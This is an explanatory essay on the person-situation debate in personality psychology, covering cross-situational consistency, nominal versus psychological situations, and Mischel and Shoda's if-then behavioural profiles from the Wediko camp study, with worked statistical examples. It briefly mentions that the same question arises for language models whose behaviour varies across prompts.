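# Nominal and Psychological Situations, If-Then Behavioural Profiles, and Traits in Language Models

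## Why behaviour that varies across situations was a problem for traits

Traits, the central concept of personality psychology, are lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways. For much of the twentieth century, researchers expected a broad trait such as honesty or sociability to show in many kinds of situation. But when they observed the same people in different situations, they mostly found that people who showed a trait strongly in one situation did not stand out in another. The psychologist Walter Mischel's work set off a long dispute over this finding, known as the person-situation debate. He and Yuichi Shoda later argued that researchers had been sorting situations by the wrong features, and that sorting them by better ones reveals stable patterns of behaviour of the form "if this happens, she does that".

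Early researchers used a stricter notion of a trait than the everyday one, which lets us call a friend generous despite the odd lapse. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the simplest research version, in which traits correspond directly to behaviour, so a more conscientious person behaves more conscientiously. A child who is more honest than her classmates should then act more honestly than they do in the examination room, on the playing field and at home. If we draw her behaviour across many situations as a line, then on this view her trait sets the height of the line, and its rises and falls have nothing to do with her personality.

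### Consistency and stability

The strict notion predicts how people compare with one another across situations, and researchers tested this prediction with the cross-situational consistency coefficient. They compute it by measuring one behaviour, such as talkativeness, in the same people in two situations and correlating the two sets of scores. The coefficient is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position, and about 0 if position in one situation does not predict position in the other. With more than two situations, researchers can average the coefficients over all the pairs.

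This test is easier to pass than it may sound. Nearly everybody talks less in a seminar than at a party, but that shared drop doesn't affect the coefficient. As *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) explains, the coefficient depends on whether the most talkative people at the party are still the most talkative in the seminar. A low coefficient therefore means that people adjust differently to the two situations, enough to change their rank order.

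Temporal stability is how far people keep their relative position when the same kind of situation recurs. It is easy to confuse with cross-situational consistency, and the two overlap in practice. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, point out that some time always passes between measurements in two situations, and that no situation recurs exactly. But stability and consistency can differ greatly. Mischel and Philip Peake repeatedly observed conscientious behaviour among students at a college in the American Midwest, in classrooms, dormitories and the library, over a semester. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, reports that the students were stable over time within highly similar situations, but their behaviour varied a good deal from one type of situation to another.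 The students' impressions of their own consistency were related to their stability over time, but not to the variation between types of situation. That may be part of why people so easily believe in broad traits. Someone who is reliably early for the same class every week feels like a punctual person, even if she is often late for other appointments.

### The early evidence

In one of two influential studies from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928) gave large numbers of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in tests, games and other settings where the children had reason to think nobody would notice. The experimenters could detect the cheating, and they found that children who cheated in one setting were only somewhat more likely to cheat in another. Fleeson lists this work among the studies in which correlations between behaviour in different situations were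 no higher than about .3 to .4. Some philosophers have since used the honesty data to argue against the idea of a virtuous character.

Theodore Newcomb (1929) studied extraversion and introversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp. His data were daily records of remembered incidents, organised by specific questions, such as how much of the time a boy talked at table or how much of it he spent working or playing alone. By Mischel's account, the average correlation across situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero. Newcomb was so surprised that he left the field and became a social psychologist, studying the culture of Bennington College.

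A correlation of .14 is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a boy who is above average in one situation has about a 54 per cent chance of being above average in another, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. An observer who had watched a boy at dinner would have learned almost nothing about how he would behave on a hike. Even a correlation of .4, the top of the range that Fleeson gives, raises the chance to only about 63 per cent.

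For half a century, researchers kept getting results similar to Newcomb's with other behaviours and methods, so flaws in his measurements are unlikely to be the whole explanation. He relied on what people remembered of each day, and careless records lower any correlation. But when Mischel went back to a summer camp decades later, with video cameras and well-trained observers, he and his colleagues again found that children's aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict their aggression in another.

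### What Mischel claimed in 1968

Mischel gathered the existing evidence in a monograph, *Personality and Assessment*. He concluded, as he later summarised it, that researchers had for years "been looking in the wrong places, guided by untenable assumptions". He was referring to the assumption that traits correspond directly to behaviour. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* states his thesis more bluntly, saying that behaviour is too inconsistent for global traits to characterise people accurately.

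Mischel (1968) made a strong claim, but many readers took away a stronger one. According to Fleeson, early evidence that behaviour varies across situations led many psychologists to conclude that traits do not exist, that people do not differ from one another, and that nobody needs to study personality. Mischel recalled that most personality psychologists saw the book as an attack on their field that exaggerated the power of situations. Yet according to the publisher's summary of the reissued book, he wanted to bring the situation into the study of personality, with an emphasis on the meaning that stimuli acquire. That meaning can differ from person to person, so emphasising it still takes the person into account. Diener and Larsen note that Mischel also accepted that people are probably consistent in their cognitive abilities and styles. By 1979 he was writing that behaviour is substantially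 stable over time.

Much of this comes from Mischel looking back at a book that had made him famous and unpopular, so it calls for some caution. He was still explaining "what it said and did not say" in Mischel (2009), *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*. But the narrower reading is also the one the data support. Low coefficients count heavily against the strict notion that a person's relative position should hold in every relevant situation. They don't show that people are alike on the whole or that the variation within each person is random.

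The debate that followed lasted through the 1970s and into the early 1980s, and for much of it both sides assumed that the more the situation explained, the less the person could. Some defenders of trait theory proposed ways around the coefficients. One was that a single trait can produce different behaviours in different situations, and another was that only some people are consistent on any given trait. Diener and Larsen observed that these replies all start from the premise that people's responses are not consistent across situations.

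### The reply from averages

Seymour Epstein (1979) gave the most widely accepted reply. He made the same admission but shifted the focus from single acts to averages. He argued that a single act is a poor measure of a disposition, much as a single question is a poor measure of somebody's knowledge of history, because mood, chance and the particulars of the moment all affect what a person does. His remedy was aggregation, which means observing each person many times and comparing people's averages. He showed for a number of different responses that these averages become more reliable as they include more occasions.

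The statistics behind this were already old. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from the beginning of the twentieth century, gives the correlation to expect between two averages when one knows the correlation between single observations:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between single situations, k is the number of situations in each average, and r_k is the expected correlation between two such averages that share no situations.

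The formula follows if each person's score in a situation is the sum of a constant part, which is the same in every situation, and a deviation specific to that situation, with the deviations unrelated to one another. If the scores are scaled so that their variance (their spread across people) is 1, the constant part has variance r, because it is all that two situations have in common, and the deviations have variance 1 − r. Averaging over k situations leaves the constant part unchanged, but the deviations partly cancel and their variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such averages is the shared variance divided by the total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula.

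If r is .13, close to Newcomb's figure, and each average covers 20 situations, the numerator is 20 × .13 = 2.6 and the denominator is 1 + 19 × .13 = 3.47, so the expected correlation is about .75. With 5 situations in each average it would be about .43, and with 60 about .90. Any r above zero produces a high correlation if enough situations are averaged. The coefficients that led Newcomb to leave the field are therefore compatible with large and dependable differences between people's averages.

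Diener and Larsen's own data show the effect, at least for feelings. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and at each alarm the student filled in a form about mood and current activity. The students reported on 3,512 occasions, which Diener and Larsen could sort by whether the student was working or at leisure, alone or in conversation, in a novel setting or a typical one. Single responses were rarely highly consistent, but students' average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations, with correlations of about .8 over three weeks for pleasant and for unpleasant feelings. These are self-reports of mood, which may well be steadier than conduct, so the figures don't apply directly to honesty or aggression.

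Averaging behaviour across situations shows the overall differences between people. Some people really are more sociable or more punctual on the whole than others, and Mischel and Shoda fully accept this. For many purposes, these overall differences are what we want to know. An employer hiring a night watchman, for example, cares about how he will perform over many nights.

Averaging helps much less in predicting behaviour on any one night. On the assumptions behind the formula, and with r at .13, a person's average over 20 situations would correlate only about .31 with their behaviour in a twenty-first. Observing more situations adds little, because the correlation cannot exceed the square root of r, which is .36. The .75 and the .31 describe the same people, and a good part of the debate consisted of one side citing the first kind of number and the other citing the second.

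Averaging also discards information about the situations in which each person acts as he does. Mischel asks us to imagine two men with the same average level of aggression. One bullies those he has power over and is charming to those with power over him, and the other does the reverse. Nobody who worked with both would call them similar. Mischel and Shoda compare this loss to what meteorology would lose by studying only climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such trends would give up on forecasting the weather and would understand less of the atmospheric processes that produce it.

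Whether this loss matters depends on whether the deviations are unrelated to one another, as the derivation above assumes. If the bully's pattern recurs month after month, as Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright later found such patterns did among children at a camp, then averaging removes information about him as well as noise. A high correlation between averages can't settle the question, because it would be high either way.

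### Distributions of behaviour

William Fleeson later developed a version of the averaging view that allowed for more variation within each person. In his studies, people carried small electronic devices for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each of five broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Fleeson calls the record of how often a person acted at each level of a trait a density distribution. The typical distribution was wide. One person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages differed from one another, and about as much as their emotions did. But the centre of each distribution hardly moved, and people's averages in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages in another.

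Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, the situationists about behaviour at a given moment and the trait theorists about how a person tends to behave over time. This fairly settles the argument over whether people differ. But the figure of .9 is unsurprising given the formula, because with five reports a day, or 35 in a week, a correlation of only .2 between single moments would be enough to produce it. Two ordinary weeks also contain much the same lectures, meals and friends, which might partly explain why a student's average stays steady. Fleeson says that traits cannot explain why a person acts differently on different occasions, and he leaves that to research on how people perceive situations and react to them.

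The same dispute has since arisen about language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text and, usually, to act as assistants. A model may appear cautious under one prompt (the text a user or developer gives it to respond to) and reckless under another. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that it has no traits.

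## Nominal situations and psychological situations

Whether changeable behaviour counts against a trait depends partly on how one defines a situation. A nominal situation is defined by its outward label, usually a place or an activity. Mischel and Shoda give woodworking, arithmetic tests, dining halls and school playgrounds as examples, and note that most studies of consistency, including Hartshorne and May's and Newcomb's, divided behaviour this way. A psychological situation is defined by the features that affect how the individual processes it and responds, such as a peer's teasing or a partner's inattention.

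The same event can be described as both a nominal and a psychological situation. Suppose a boy is eating lunch in the dining hall when another boy makes fun of his glasses. The nominal situation is lunch, but psychologically the event may have more in common with an insult on yesterday's hike than with the rest of the meal.

Some psychologists, including Krahé (1990) in *Situation Cognition and Coherence in Personality*, define the psychological situation as the person's subjective interpretation of situational cues, as opposed to a description in physical terms. This definition usually agrees with a definition by effect, but the latter also covers things people respond to without consciously interpreting them. It also covers events inside the person, such as moods and imagined scenes, which Mischel and Shoda count among the features that can set off a reaction. "When lonely" can therefore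 be a psychological situation even though no place corresponds to it.

### Lewin, Murray and Kelly

The idea is older than the dispute over traits. Kurt Lewin, a German psychologist who served in the artillery in the First World War, described in a 1917 essay how a landscape changes for a soldier approaching the front. In peacetime the countryside seems to extend equally in every direction, but near the front it seems to have a direction and a boundary, though a map would show no difference. In *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936), Lewin wrote that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment, which together make up the "life space", meaning all the facts that affect what someone does at a given moment. These include facts that the person isn't constantly thinking about. Lewin gave the example of a small child playing in the garden, who behaves differently when he knows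 that his mother is at home, though he is presumably not thinking of her the whole time.

The American psychologist Henry Murray made the distinction sharper two years later in *Explorations in Personality*. He used the word "press" for what an environment can do to or for a person, such as reject him or offer him company. Alpha press is what exists, as far as outside inquiry can establish, and beta press is what the person perceives. Murray expected behaviour to follow beta press more closely, but he kept both terms because comparing them can distinguish somebody who perceives hostility where careful observers find none from somebody who has hostile neighbours.

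George Kelly, who taught Mischel at Ohio State University, asked how a person perceives one event as like another. In *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955) he proposed that people sort the world with constructs, which are contrasts such as "safe or risky" and "on my side or against me". To elicit someone's constructs, Kelly named three people from their life and asked how two were alike and different from the third. The answers varied a great deal between individuals. Events never repeat exactly, and on Kelly's account a person's constructs determine which events that person will treat as repeats of the same event. A researcher who uses different constructs may therefore see inconsistency where the person is doing the same thing each time.

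Mischel and Shoda name all three men as pioneers of their approach. None of them left a method for finding which features of a situation matter to a given group of people, and for decades researchers praised the concept of the psychological situation more than they studied it. Krahé complained that the researchers who gave it a central place in their theories had never said how people represent the features of situations, or what makes two situations seem alike.

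### Why stable people could look inconsistent

Mischel and Shoda's case against nominal units rests on four claims.

1. What a person does depends on the features of the situation to which that person responds, and its label may not mention them.
2. One nominal situation contains many such features, and one feature recurs in many nominal situations.
3. People differ in which features they respond to, and in how they respond.
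4. Nominal situations differ in how often each feature occurs in them.

Findings about nominal situations therefore generalise poorly. Suppose we learn that a girl reliably loses her temper in woodworking. That finding may be stable, but we can't use it to predict how she will behave in the dining hall or at home. If we learn instead that she loses her temper when an adult corrects her in front of other children, we can predict her behaviour wherever that happens, including places where nobody has observed her.

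The argument also implies low consistency, but only if people differ in their responses, since a reaction that everybody shares leaves their rank order unchanged. Mischel and Shoda imagine a woman who becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man who is happier alone and becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. In one setting people rarely start conversations, and in another they often do. She is more irritable than he is in the first setting and less irritable in the second, so their rank order reverses even though neither has changed.

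Behaviour in two nominal situations can correlate weakly just because they contain different mixtures of the same psychological situations. Suppose that children's aggression depends only on their tendencies to respond aggressively to teasing by peers (T) and to warnings from adults (W), and that these tendencies are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If 80 per cent of the relevant events on the playground are teasing and 20 per cent are warnings, a child's playground score is .8T + .2W. If the classroom has the opposite mixture, the classroom score is .2T + .8W. The covariance of the two scores is .8 × .2 + .2 × .8 = .32, the variance of each is .64 + .04 = .68, and the correlation is .32/.68, or about .47. With mixtures of 95 to 5 and 5 to 95, the correlation falls to about .10, even though T and W still perfectly predict every child's score in both settings.

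By the same calculation, if the playground and the classroom had the same mixture of events, the correlation would be 1, however many features each contained. Mixed situations therefore lower the correlation only if their mixtures differ, and with only two features they have to differ a great deal to produce correlations as low as Newcomb's. Real data involve more than two features, and careless records and passing moods lower the correlations further. People can therefore be stable and still show low consistency across nominal situations, but only observation can establish whether the people in a given study were stable.

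Dividing behaviour by psychological features also did not make the children in the later camp study consistent from one type of situation to the next. Mischel expects this, because he sees no theoretical reason for a person to behave alike in two psychological situations unless the two have equivalent meanings for that person. He adds that people generally do better if they make fine distinctions between situations, because small differences in behaviour can have different consequences. He argues instead for consistency within a type of psychological situation, across the many places where that type occurs.

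### Choosing the situations at Wediko

To test this, Mischel, Shoda and Wright needed to know which features of situations mattered to the children they were going to observe. The children were 7 to 13 years old and attended Wediko, a residential summer camp that treated children with behaviour problems, especially aggression and poor self-control.

In a preliminary study, Wright and Mischel picked out children who were clear examples of the types of behaviour that people at the camp noticed. They asked other children and staff to tell an interviewer everything about each child, "so I will know him as well as you do". They then coded the taped answers for phrases that limited a statement about behaviour to certain conditions. For example, a speaker might say that a boy hits people "when someone teases him about his glasses".

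These "when" clauses are ordinary speakers' theories of what provokes a child. Wright and Mischel used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups items by similarity, to find the features the clauses shared. They found two features, which were valence (whether the interaction was positive or negative) and whether the child was dealing with an adult counsellor or another child.

The researchers then chose examples of each combination, five events in all. They wanted events that people at the camp found psychologically important, that observers could record objectively as they happened, and that occurred often in many different nominal situations.

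| | Another child | Adult counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Teases, provokes or threatens the child | Warns the child; gives the child time out (a spell of exclusion from the group activity) |
| Positive | Starts friendly contact | Praises the child |

At Wediko the features came from people who lived with the children all day. This is clearly better than relying on an investigator's guess because, as Mischel and Shoda point out, behaviour has no reason to vary in a stable way with features that interest researchers but are trivial to the people observed.

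But the procedure also narrows what "psychological" means. The speakers were describing somebody else, so the "when" clauses record what observers thought a child reacted to. And since trained staff had to recognise the five events on sight, an event counted as teasing if it looked like teasing, however the child interpreted it. In Murray's terms, this meaning lies between alpha and beta press, since it is the one most people at the camp would have agreed on. This was a reasonable compromise because it made measurements comparable between children. These events are also much shorter than an hour of woodworking, so switching from nominal to psychological units also shortened the units, and part of any gain might come from recording behaviour moment by moment.

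### Consistency and shared features

If behaviour depends on the psychological features of situations, children's rank order should be more stable between two situations that share more of these features. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) tested this with the camp observations and found that consistency rose with the number of psychological features the situations shared.

We can see why by treating a child's score in each situation as the sum of four unrelated parts: a general level, a response to the valence, a response to the type of partner, and a remainder specific to that situation. If the total variance is 1, the correlation between two situations equals the variance of the parts they share. Two situations that share neither feature have only the general level in common. Sharing the partner type adds the partner variance, and sharing the valence as well adds the valence variance. With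 invented variances of .15 for the general level and .10 for each feature, the correlations would be .15, .25 and .35. The general level contributes equally to every pair, so it cannot explain the rise.

Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues draw a related distinction in their work on functionally equivalent situations, which are situations that play the same role for the person. They call the plain correlation between people's momentary scores simple consistency, and what remains after accounting for each person's traits residual consistency. They take residual consistency as a sign that people differ systematically in how they respond to situations, beyond what their traits would predict. In the sum above, the .20 from the two shared features would be residual consistency.

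The camp researchers derived valence and type of partner from what people said about the children, separately from the correlations, so they did not choose these features to make the correlations rise. But five situations make only ten pairs. Of these, three share neither feature, six share one, and only an adult's warning and an adult's time out share both. Those two events may well occur minutes apart in the same quarrel, and a child who is still furious from the warning will look consistent for a reason that has little to do with lasting responses to adults.

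Evidence from other settings is consistent with this. In Sherman's *Situational Similarity and Personality Predict Behavioral Consistency*, 202 undergraduates described situations from their lives on four occasions over four weeks. Both the similarity of the situations and the students' personalities predicted how consistently they behaved. In three studies, each with fewer than thirty participants, Krahé asked people for situations that made them anxious and found that the more alike the situations seemed to a person, the more similarly that person behaved in them. Her method comes closest to Kelly's idea because each person judges which situations are alike. Its weakness is that the behaviour was also largely self-reported, and people who think of two situations as alike may remember or imagine acting alike in them.

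Some shared features also matter more than others. *Cross-Situational Generality and the Interpersonal Circumplex* used participants' records of their social interactions over twenty days, covering dominance, submissiveness, agreeableness and quarrelsomeness. People's relative standing on these traits carried over only modestly, or poorly, between encounters that differed in the other person's power and status, such as those with a supervisor and those with a co-worker. It carried over moderately well across situations that the study defined by the communal side of the relationship. A researcher who recorded only that a person was "at work" would have grouped meetings with supervisors and co-workers together, averaging over the differences in power and status that mattered most.

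### Cues, characteristics and classes

The word "feature" has so far covered several kinds of thing, but psychologists who study situations now distinguish three kinds of information. Cues are what is physically there, including the people, objects, place and events. Characteristics are what the situation means psychologically, for example that it is threatening or dull. Classes are groups of similar situations. When the boy in the dining hall hears a remark about his glasses, the cues include the other boy, the table and the words. One characteristic is hostility, and the class might be "provocations by peers".

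The distinction between cues, characteristics and classes does not match exactly the one between nominal and psychological situations. A nominal situation is usually a class that researchers form from cues such as place and activity, for example "lunch" or "hike". They can also form classes from characteristics, for example "provocation" or "welcome". The five situations at Wediko draw on both cues and characteristics. Anybody can check whether the partner is an adult, which is a cue, but whether a remark is a tease depends partly on the words and partly on what they mean. Researchers who use a characteristic always have to decide whose judgement of it to use. Taxonomies such as the eight DIAMONDS describe situations by their characteristics.

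A feature of a situation is active if its presence or absence changes the response of the individual studied. Mischel and Shoda write of the "active psychological ingredients" of situations, and say that each person has a set of them, some shared with others and some unique to that person. A feature can be conspicuous but inactive, like the colour of the dining-hall walls, or active without the person noticing it, like the mother indoors in Lewin's example. We can test whether a feature is active by comparing occasions that differ in that feature but are otherwise as alike as possible.

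Features that affect most people are convenient because they let a researcher compare everyone on the same units. Teasing, for example, probably affects nearly every child at a camp, though not in the same direction or to the same degree. But if a child's temper depends on something outside a set of common features, such as whether his older brother is watching, he will look erratic in the records. Observing the same five events for longer would not reveal the pattern, though interviewing his brother might.

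### Three difficult cases

Mischel and Shoda mention an adolescent who has milk spilled on him in a cafeteria queue and takes it as teasing. Suppose he hits the boy who spilled it. An observer who saw an accident will record unprovoked aggression, and the episode will count against a pattern such as "he hits people when they tease him". But it fits the pattern if we go by what the adolescent perceived. In Murray's terms, the alpha press was an accident and the beta press was an insult, and we can learn something about him from the difference.

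If our only reason for thinking that he felt teased is that he hit somebody, the explanation is circular. We need separate evidence of how he interprets such events, which experiments can provide. Kenneth Dodge (1980) led boys to believe that an unseen peer had spoiled a puzzle they were working on, and varied whether the peer's intentions seemed hostile, friendly or unclear. Aggressive boys and other boys responded much alike when the intention was clear. When it was unclear, the aggressive boys responded as if it had been hostile. If we had a record like this for a boy, we could predict an aggressive response to a spill in the cafeteria queue before it happened.

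The playground poses a different problem, because a child can be both praised and threatened there within the same minute. Two boys might each hit somebody four times there in a week, one after being teased twenty times and the other after being teased only five. Their playground scores are identical, but the second boy was four times as likely to respond to teasing with violence, and the first was teased four times as often. The nominal total multiplies how often something happens to a child by how often the child responds to it in a given way, so separating the two requires a record of the events. Mischel and Shoda regard the first quantity as interesting in its own right. One child at a camp may have many friendly and hostile encounters while another is hardly ever approached, and people's own behaviour partly determines which encounters they have.

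Some nominal situations have consistent psychological features. Almost everyone who enters an examination hall on the day of an exam faces evaluation, silence and the chance of failure. Ceremonies are similar, and Krahé's *Personality and Social Psychology* gives them as a case where the demand for a particular kind of behaviour can be very strong. A study that used the labels of such places to stand for their psychological features would lose little. Labels are poor guides where the features vary widely within the place, as on a playground, or occur just as often elsewhere.

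A place can also be an active feature for one person. Imagine a girl who was once humiliated in the camp dining hall and has been tense there ever since, even when the other children are kind to her. The room itself is part of what she reacts to. We could check this by moving the same meal, with the same company, to another building. If she relaxes, the dining hall belongs in the description of her psychological situation, although it would be a poor unit for the rest of the camp.

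## If-then profiles: how they are measured and how stable they are

An if-then profile shows how much of one behaviour a person displays in each of several kinds of situation. If a boy swears when other children tease him, goes quiet when an adult warns him and chats when somebody is friendly, his profile for verbal aggression has one peak and two low points. We can draw a profile from any set of scores, so we have to observe the person again to find out whether the pattern is stable.

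The strict notion of a trait implies that a person's if-then profile would not repeat once we have allowed for the person's average level and the way everybody's behaviour changes from one situation to another. On that view, anything left over is noise.

### From counts to a coefficient

Shoda, Mischel and Wright tested this at Wediko, the summer camp where they had chosen five kinds of event based on how people there described one another. Their procedure, which Mischel and Shoda summarise, has four steps.

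1. For each child, count how often the behaviour occurs in each kind of situation, as a share of the times the child meets that situation.
2. Convert each rate to a standard score, by subtracting the average rate of all the children in that situation and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical distance of a child from that average).
3. Repeat both steps with a separate set of observations, so that no event counts towards both profiles.
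4. Correlate the child's two rows of standard scores.

The result of the last step is the child's profile stability. If z₁ⱼ and z₂ⱼ are the child's standard scores in situation j in the two sets of observations, and m₁ and m₂ are the child's averages over all the situations, it is

r = Σ(z₁ⱼ − m₁)(z₂ⱼ − m₂) / √[Σ(z₁ⱼ − m₁)² × Σ(z₂ⱼ − m₂)²]

where each sum runs over the situations. This is an ordinary correlation. The unusual thing about it is that it runs across situations within one child, whereas the consistency coefficient runs across children.

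Suppose we record how often a girl is verbally aggressive in four kinds of situation. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the group's averages and standard deviations are the same in both sets of observations.

| | Peer teases | Adult warns | Peer is friendly | Adult praises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average (standard deviation), % | 40 (20) | 20 (10) | 10 (5) | 5 (5) |
| Girl's rate, first set, % | 40 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
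| Girl's rate, second set, % | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Standard score, first set | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard score, second set | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The standard scores in each row average .5. Subtracting .5 from each score leaves −.5, 1.5, .5 and −1.5 in the first row, and .5, 1.5, −.5 and −1.5 in the second. The products of the paired numbers add up to 4 and the squares in each row add up to 5, so the girl's profile stability is 4/√(5 × 5), or .8.

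Her raw rates would have been misleading. Across both sets, she is most aggressive when peers tease her, but so is everyone else. She stands out in her reaction to a warning, where she is two standard deviations above the average in both sets. Raw rates would also make almost anyone look stable. A child who matched the group average in every situation would score 40, 20, 10 and 5 in both sets, so the two raw profiles would correlate perfectly even though nothing in them is specific to that child. Standardizing within each situation removes the part of the pattern that everyone shares.

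The correlation then removes the child's own average. A boy whose standard scores were all one unit lower than the girl's would also get .8, though he is less aggressive than she is in every situation. So the coefficient measures whether the shape of a profile repeats, and ignores both its elevation and its depth. If the girl's departures from her average were a tenth of the size, her stability would still be .8, though the pattern would be too slight for anyone at the camp to notice.

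Standard scores also depend on the comparison group. Many of the children at Wediko were there because of their aggression, so a child who was average for the camp might be far above average in an ordinary school. The method also fails when hardly anybody shows the behaviour. At Wediko, only one child all summer became physically aggressive in response to an adult's praise. Standard scores divide by the spread between children, which was almost zero in that situation, so the researchers could not compute five-situation profiles for physical aggression.

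### The camp results

Observers followed the children for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours each, or about four hours a day. Hardly any personality study before or since has observed people for nearly as long, which is one reason the argument still relies so heavily on the camp study.

The researchers calculated the stability of each child's profile and then averaged these values across the children. They did this first with all five situations, then with only the three negative ones: teasing by a peer, a warning from an adult, and time out.

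| Behaviour | Mean stability, five situations | Mean stability, three negative situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not computed | .32 |

If the variation left after standardizing were only noise, every mean in the table should be close to zero. All four means for the five situations are further from zero than chance would readily explain, so the strict view is wrong about these children. The mean for verbal aggression is much further from zero than the mean for prosocial talk.

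A child might have a stable profile over all five situations just because she reacts unusually strongly to unpleasant events of every sort. That tendency can't give her profile a shape across the three negative situations alone, so they provide a harder test. Mischel and Shoda describe the stabilities across these three as essentially as high as before. This is true for verbal aggression and compliance, but the figure for whining drops from .28 to .08. Perhaps the stable part of a child's whining was mostly the difference between her responses to good and bad events. However, an average over three-point profiles is a rough measure, and a drop of that size might not recur in another group.

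These figures can't show whether a stable profile reflects the child or the particular people around him. Over one summer in one place, the same adult presumably often gave a child his warnings, and the same peers often teased him. A boy who reliably shouted when warned may have been reacting to one counsellor he disliked, in which case his profile would be stable for the summer but disappear by the autumn. Observing the same children at a second camp with different staff would separate the two possibilities.

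### How little five points say about one child

Mischel and Shoda illustrate the results with two children. Child 9's verbal aggression was on average more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult gave a warning, but below the norm when a peer made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most verbally aggressive, relative to the other children, when a peer was friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning. Each profile looks like a recognisable kind of child. Profile stability was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28.

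But each of these correlations is calculated from only five pairs of scores. Two unrelated profiles of five scores, drawn at random from a normal distribution, will correlate at .49 or higher about one time in five and at .89 or higher about one time in fifty. In a group of fifty children with no stable profiles, we should therefore expect about one to have a correlation as high as Child 9's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Child 28's true stability is also wide, running from about −.7 to .96.

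A mean of .47 over a whole camp can be quite secure even though almost every individual coefficient behind it is uncertain, because the chance errors go in both directions and mostly cancel when we average them. The uncertainty in the individual coefficients does mean that nobody should diagnose a child from a profile like this. To establish one child's pattern, we would need more kinds of situation or many separate sets of observations, and ideally both.

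### Splitting the variance

Stable profiles are one of several sources of differences in scores, and researchers usually compare the sizes of these sources by dividing up the variance. *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion* (Zuroff, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) explains the division using a table with a row for each person and a column for each situation. Each person's average over the situations gives the person effect, which is the trait in the sense of elevation. Each situation's average over the people gives the situation effect. The person-by-situation effect is what remains in each cell after we subtract both, and a person's row of these remainders is the shape of their profile.

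With one observation in each cell, though, the remainder also contains error. Suppose the average score over everyone and every situation is 20, teasing raises the average child's score by 20, and one girl scores 5 points above other children overall. We would expect her to score 45 when teased, but she scores 60. The extra 15 points might reflect her particular sensitivity to teasing, or she might have slept badly. We can't tell which from that one table. If she keeps scoring about 15 points above expectation when teased, the excess is part of her profile, and if it disappears, it was error. This is why the camp procedure needs two separate sets of observations.

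The same division shows how the three coefficients in this debate fit together. Let P be the variance due to persons, I the variance due to the person-by-situation interaction, and E the error variance, after standardizing has removed the situation effect. If the errors are unrelated to one another, then

- cross-situational consistency = P / (P + I + E)
- temporal stability = (P + I) / (P + I + E)
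- profile stability ≈ I / (I + E)

Two scores from the same person in different situations share only P. Two scores from the same person in the same situation share P and I. Correlating two profiles takes out the person's average and with it, roughly, P, so that what the profiles share is I and what they don't share is E. (The last formula is approximate, because averages over a handful of situations are themselves imprecise.)

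With the invented values P = .15, I = .35 and E = .50, consistency is .15, about as low as Newcomb's figure. Temporal stability is .50, and profile stability is .35/.85, or about .41, the same as the camp's figure for compliance. A researcher who calculated only consistency would think that behaviour was close to random, even though half of the variance comes from lasting differences between people. If P and E stay the same, a larger I raises profile stability but lowers consistency.

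The stability coefficient also depends on how many observations each profile is based on. Doubling the number halves the profile's error variance. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this would raise the camp's coefficient from .47 to about .64 for verbal aggression, and from .19 to about .32 for prosocial talk. So a low coefficient may mean that people have weak profiles or only that the observers didn't watch for long enough. With 167 hours per child, too little observation seems a less likely explanation for common events, but it may well be the explanation for rare ones.

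### The students who thought they were consistent

Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen (1974) argued that a given trait applies to some people and not to others, and that studying the two groups together hides the consistency of the first. If researchers selected people who call themselves consistent on a trait, they should therefore find consistent behaviour. Bem and Allen's own data gave the idea some early support.

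Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) tested it more thoroughly at Carleton College, in the study of conscientiousness that had found students stable over time but variable between types of situation. There were 63 students, and other undergraduates at the college had supplied the behaviours and settings that counted as conscientious there. The students who saw themselves as consistent were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who saw themselves as variable. (Mischel and Shoda report that the same was true in Bem and Allen's data.)

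Shoda later reanalysed the Carleton data, this time computing profiles. Average profile stability was near .5 among the students who considered themselves consistent and trivial among the others. Mischel and Shoda conclude that people's sense of their own consistency has a basis in behaviour, but that this basis is stable profiles rather than the kind of consistency psychologists had been looking for.

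It is natural to look for I in these data because, by the formulas above, if temporal stability is high and consistency is low, the difference between them is the interaction's share of the variance. Mischel and Peake had already found that gap, so some stability of profiles was to be expected. They had also found that self-perceived consistency went with temporal stability, so the link between self-perceived consistency and profile stability was not very surprising either. The reanalysis is better seen as a clearer description of the original finding than as an independent one. It also divides 63 people into two groups, which makes each group's average uncertain.

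There is some evidence that people differ in how consistent they are in general. Diener and Larsen studied people's moods at random moments and found that a person's consistency between two situations predicted, to some extent, their consistency between two others. This partly supports Bem and Allen, at least for feelings, but it doesn't show that people can tell whether they are consistent or inconsistent.

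### Coaches, conversations and twins

The camp and college studies do not show whether profiles appear in other adults, in other behaviours, or when situations are divided differently. Later studies have examined all three questions, but they vary a lot in how well they can distinguish a lasting profile from a passing state.

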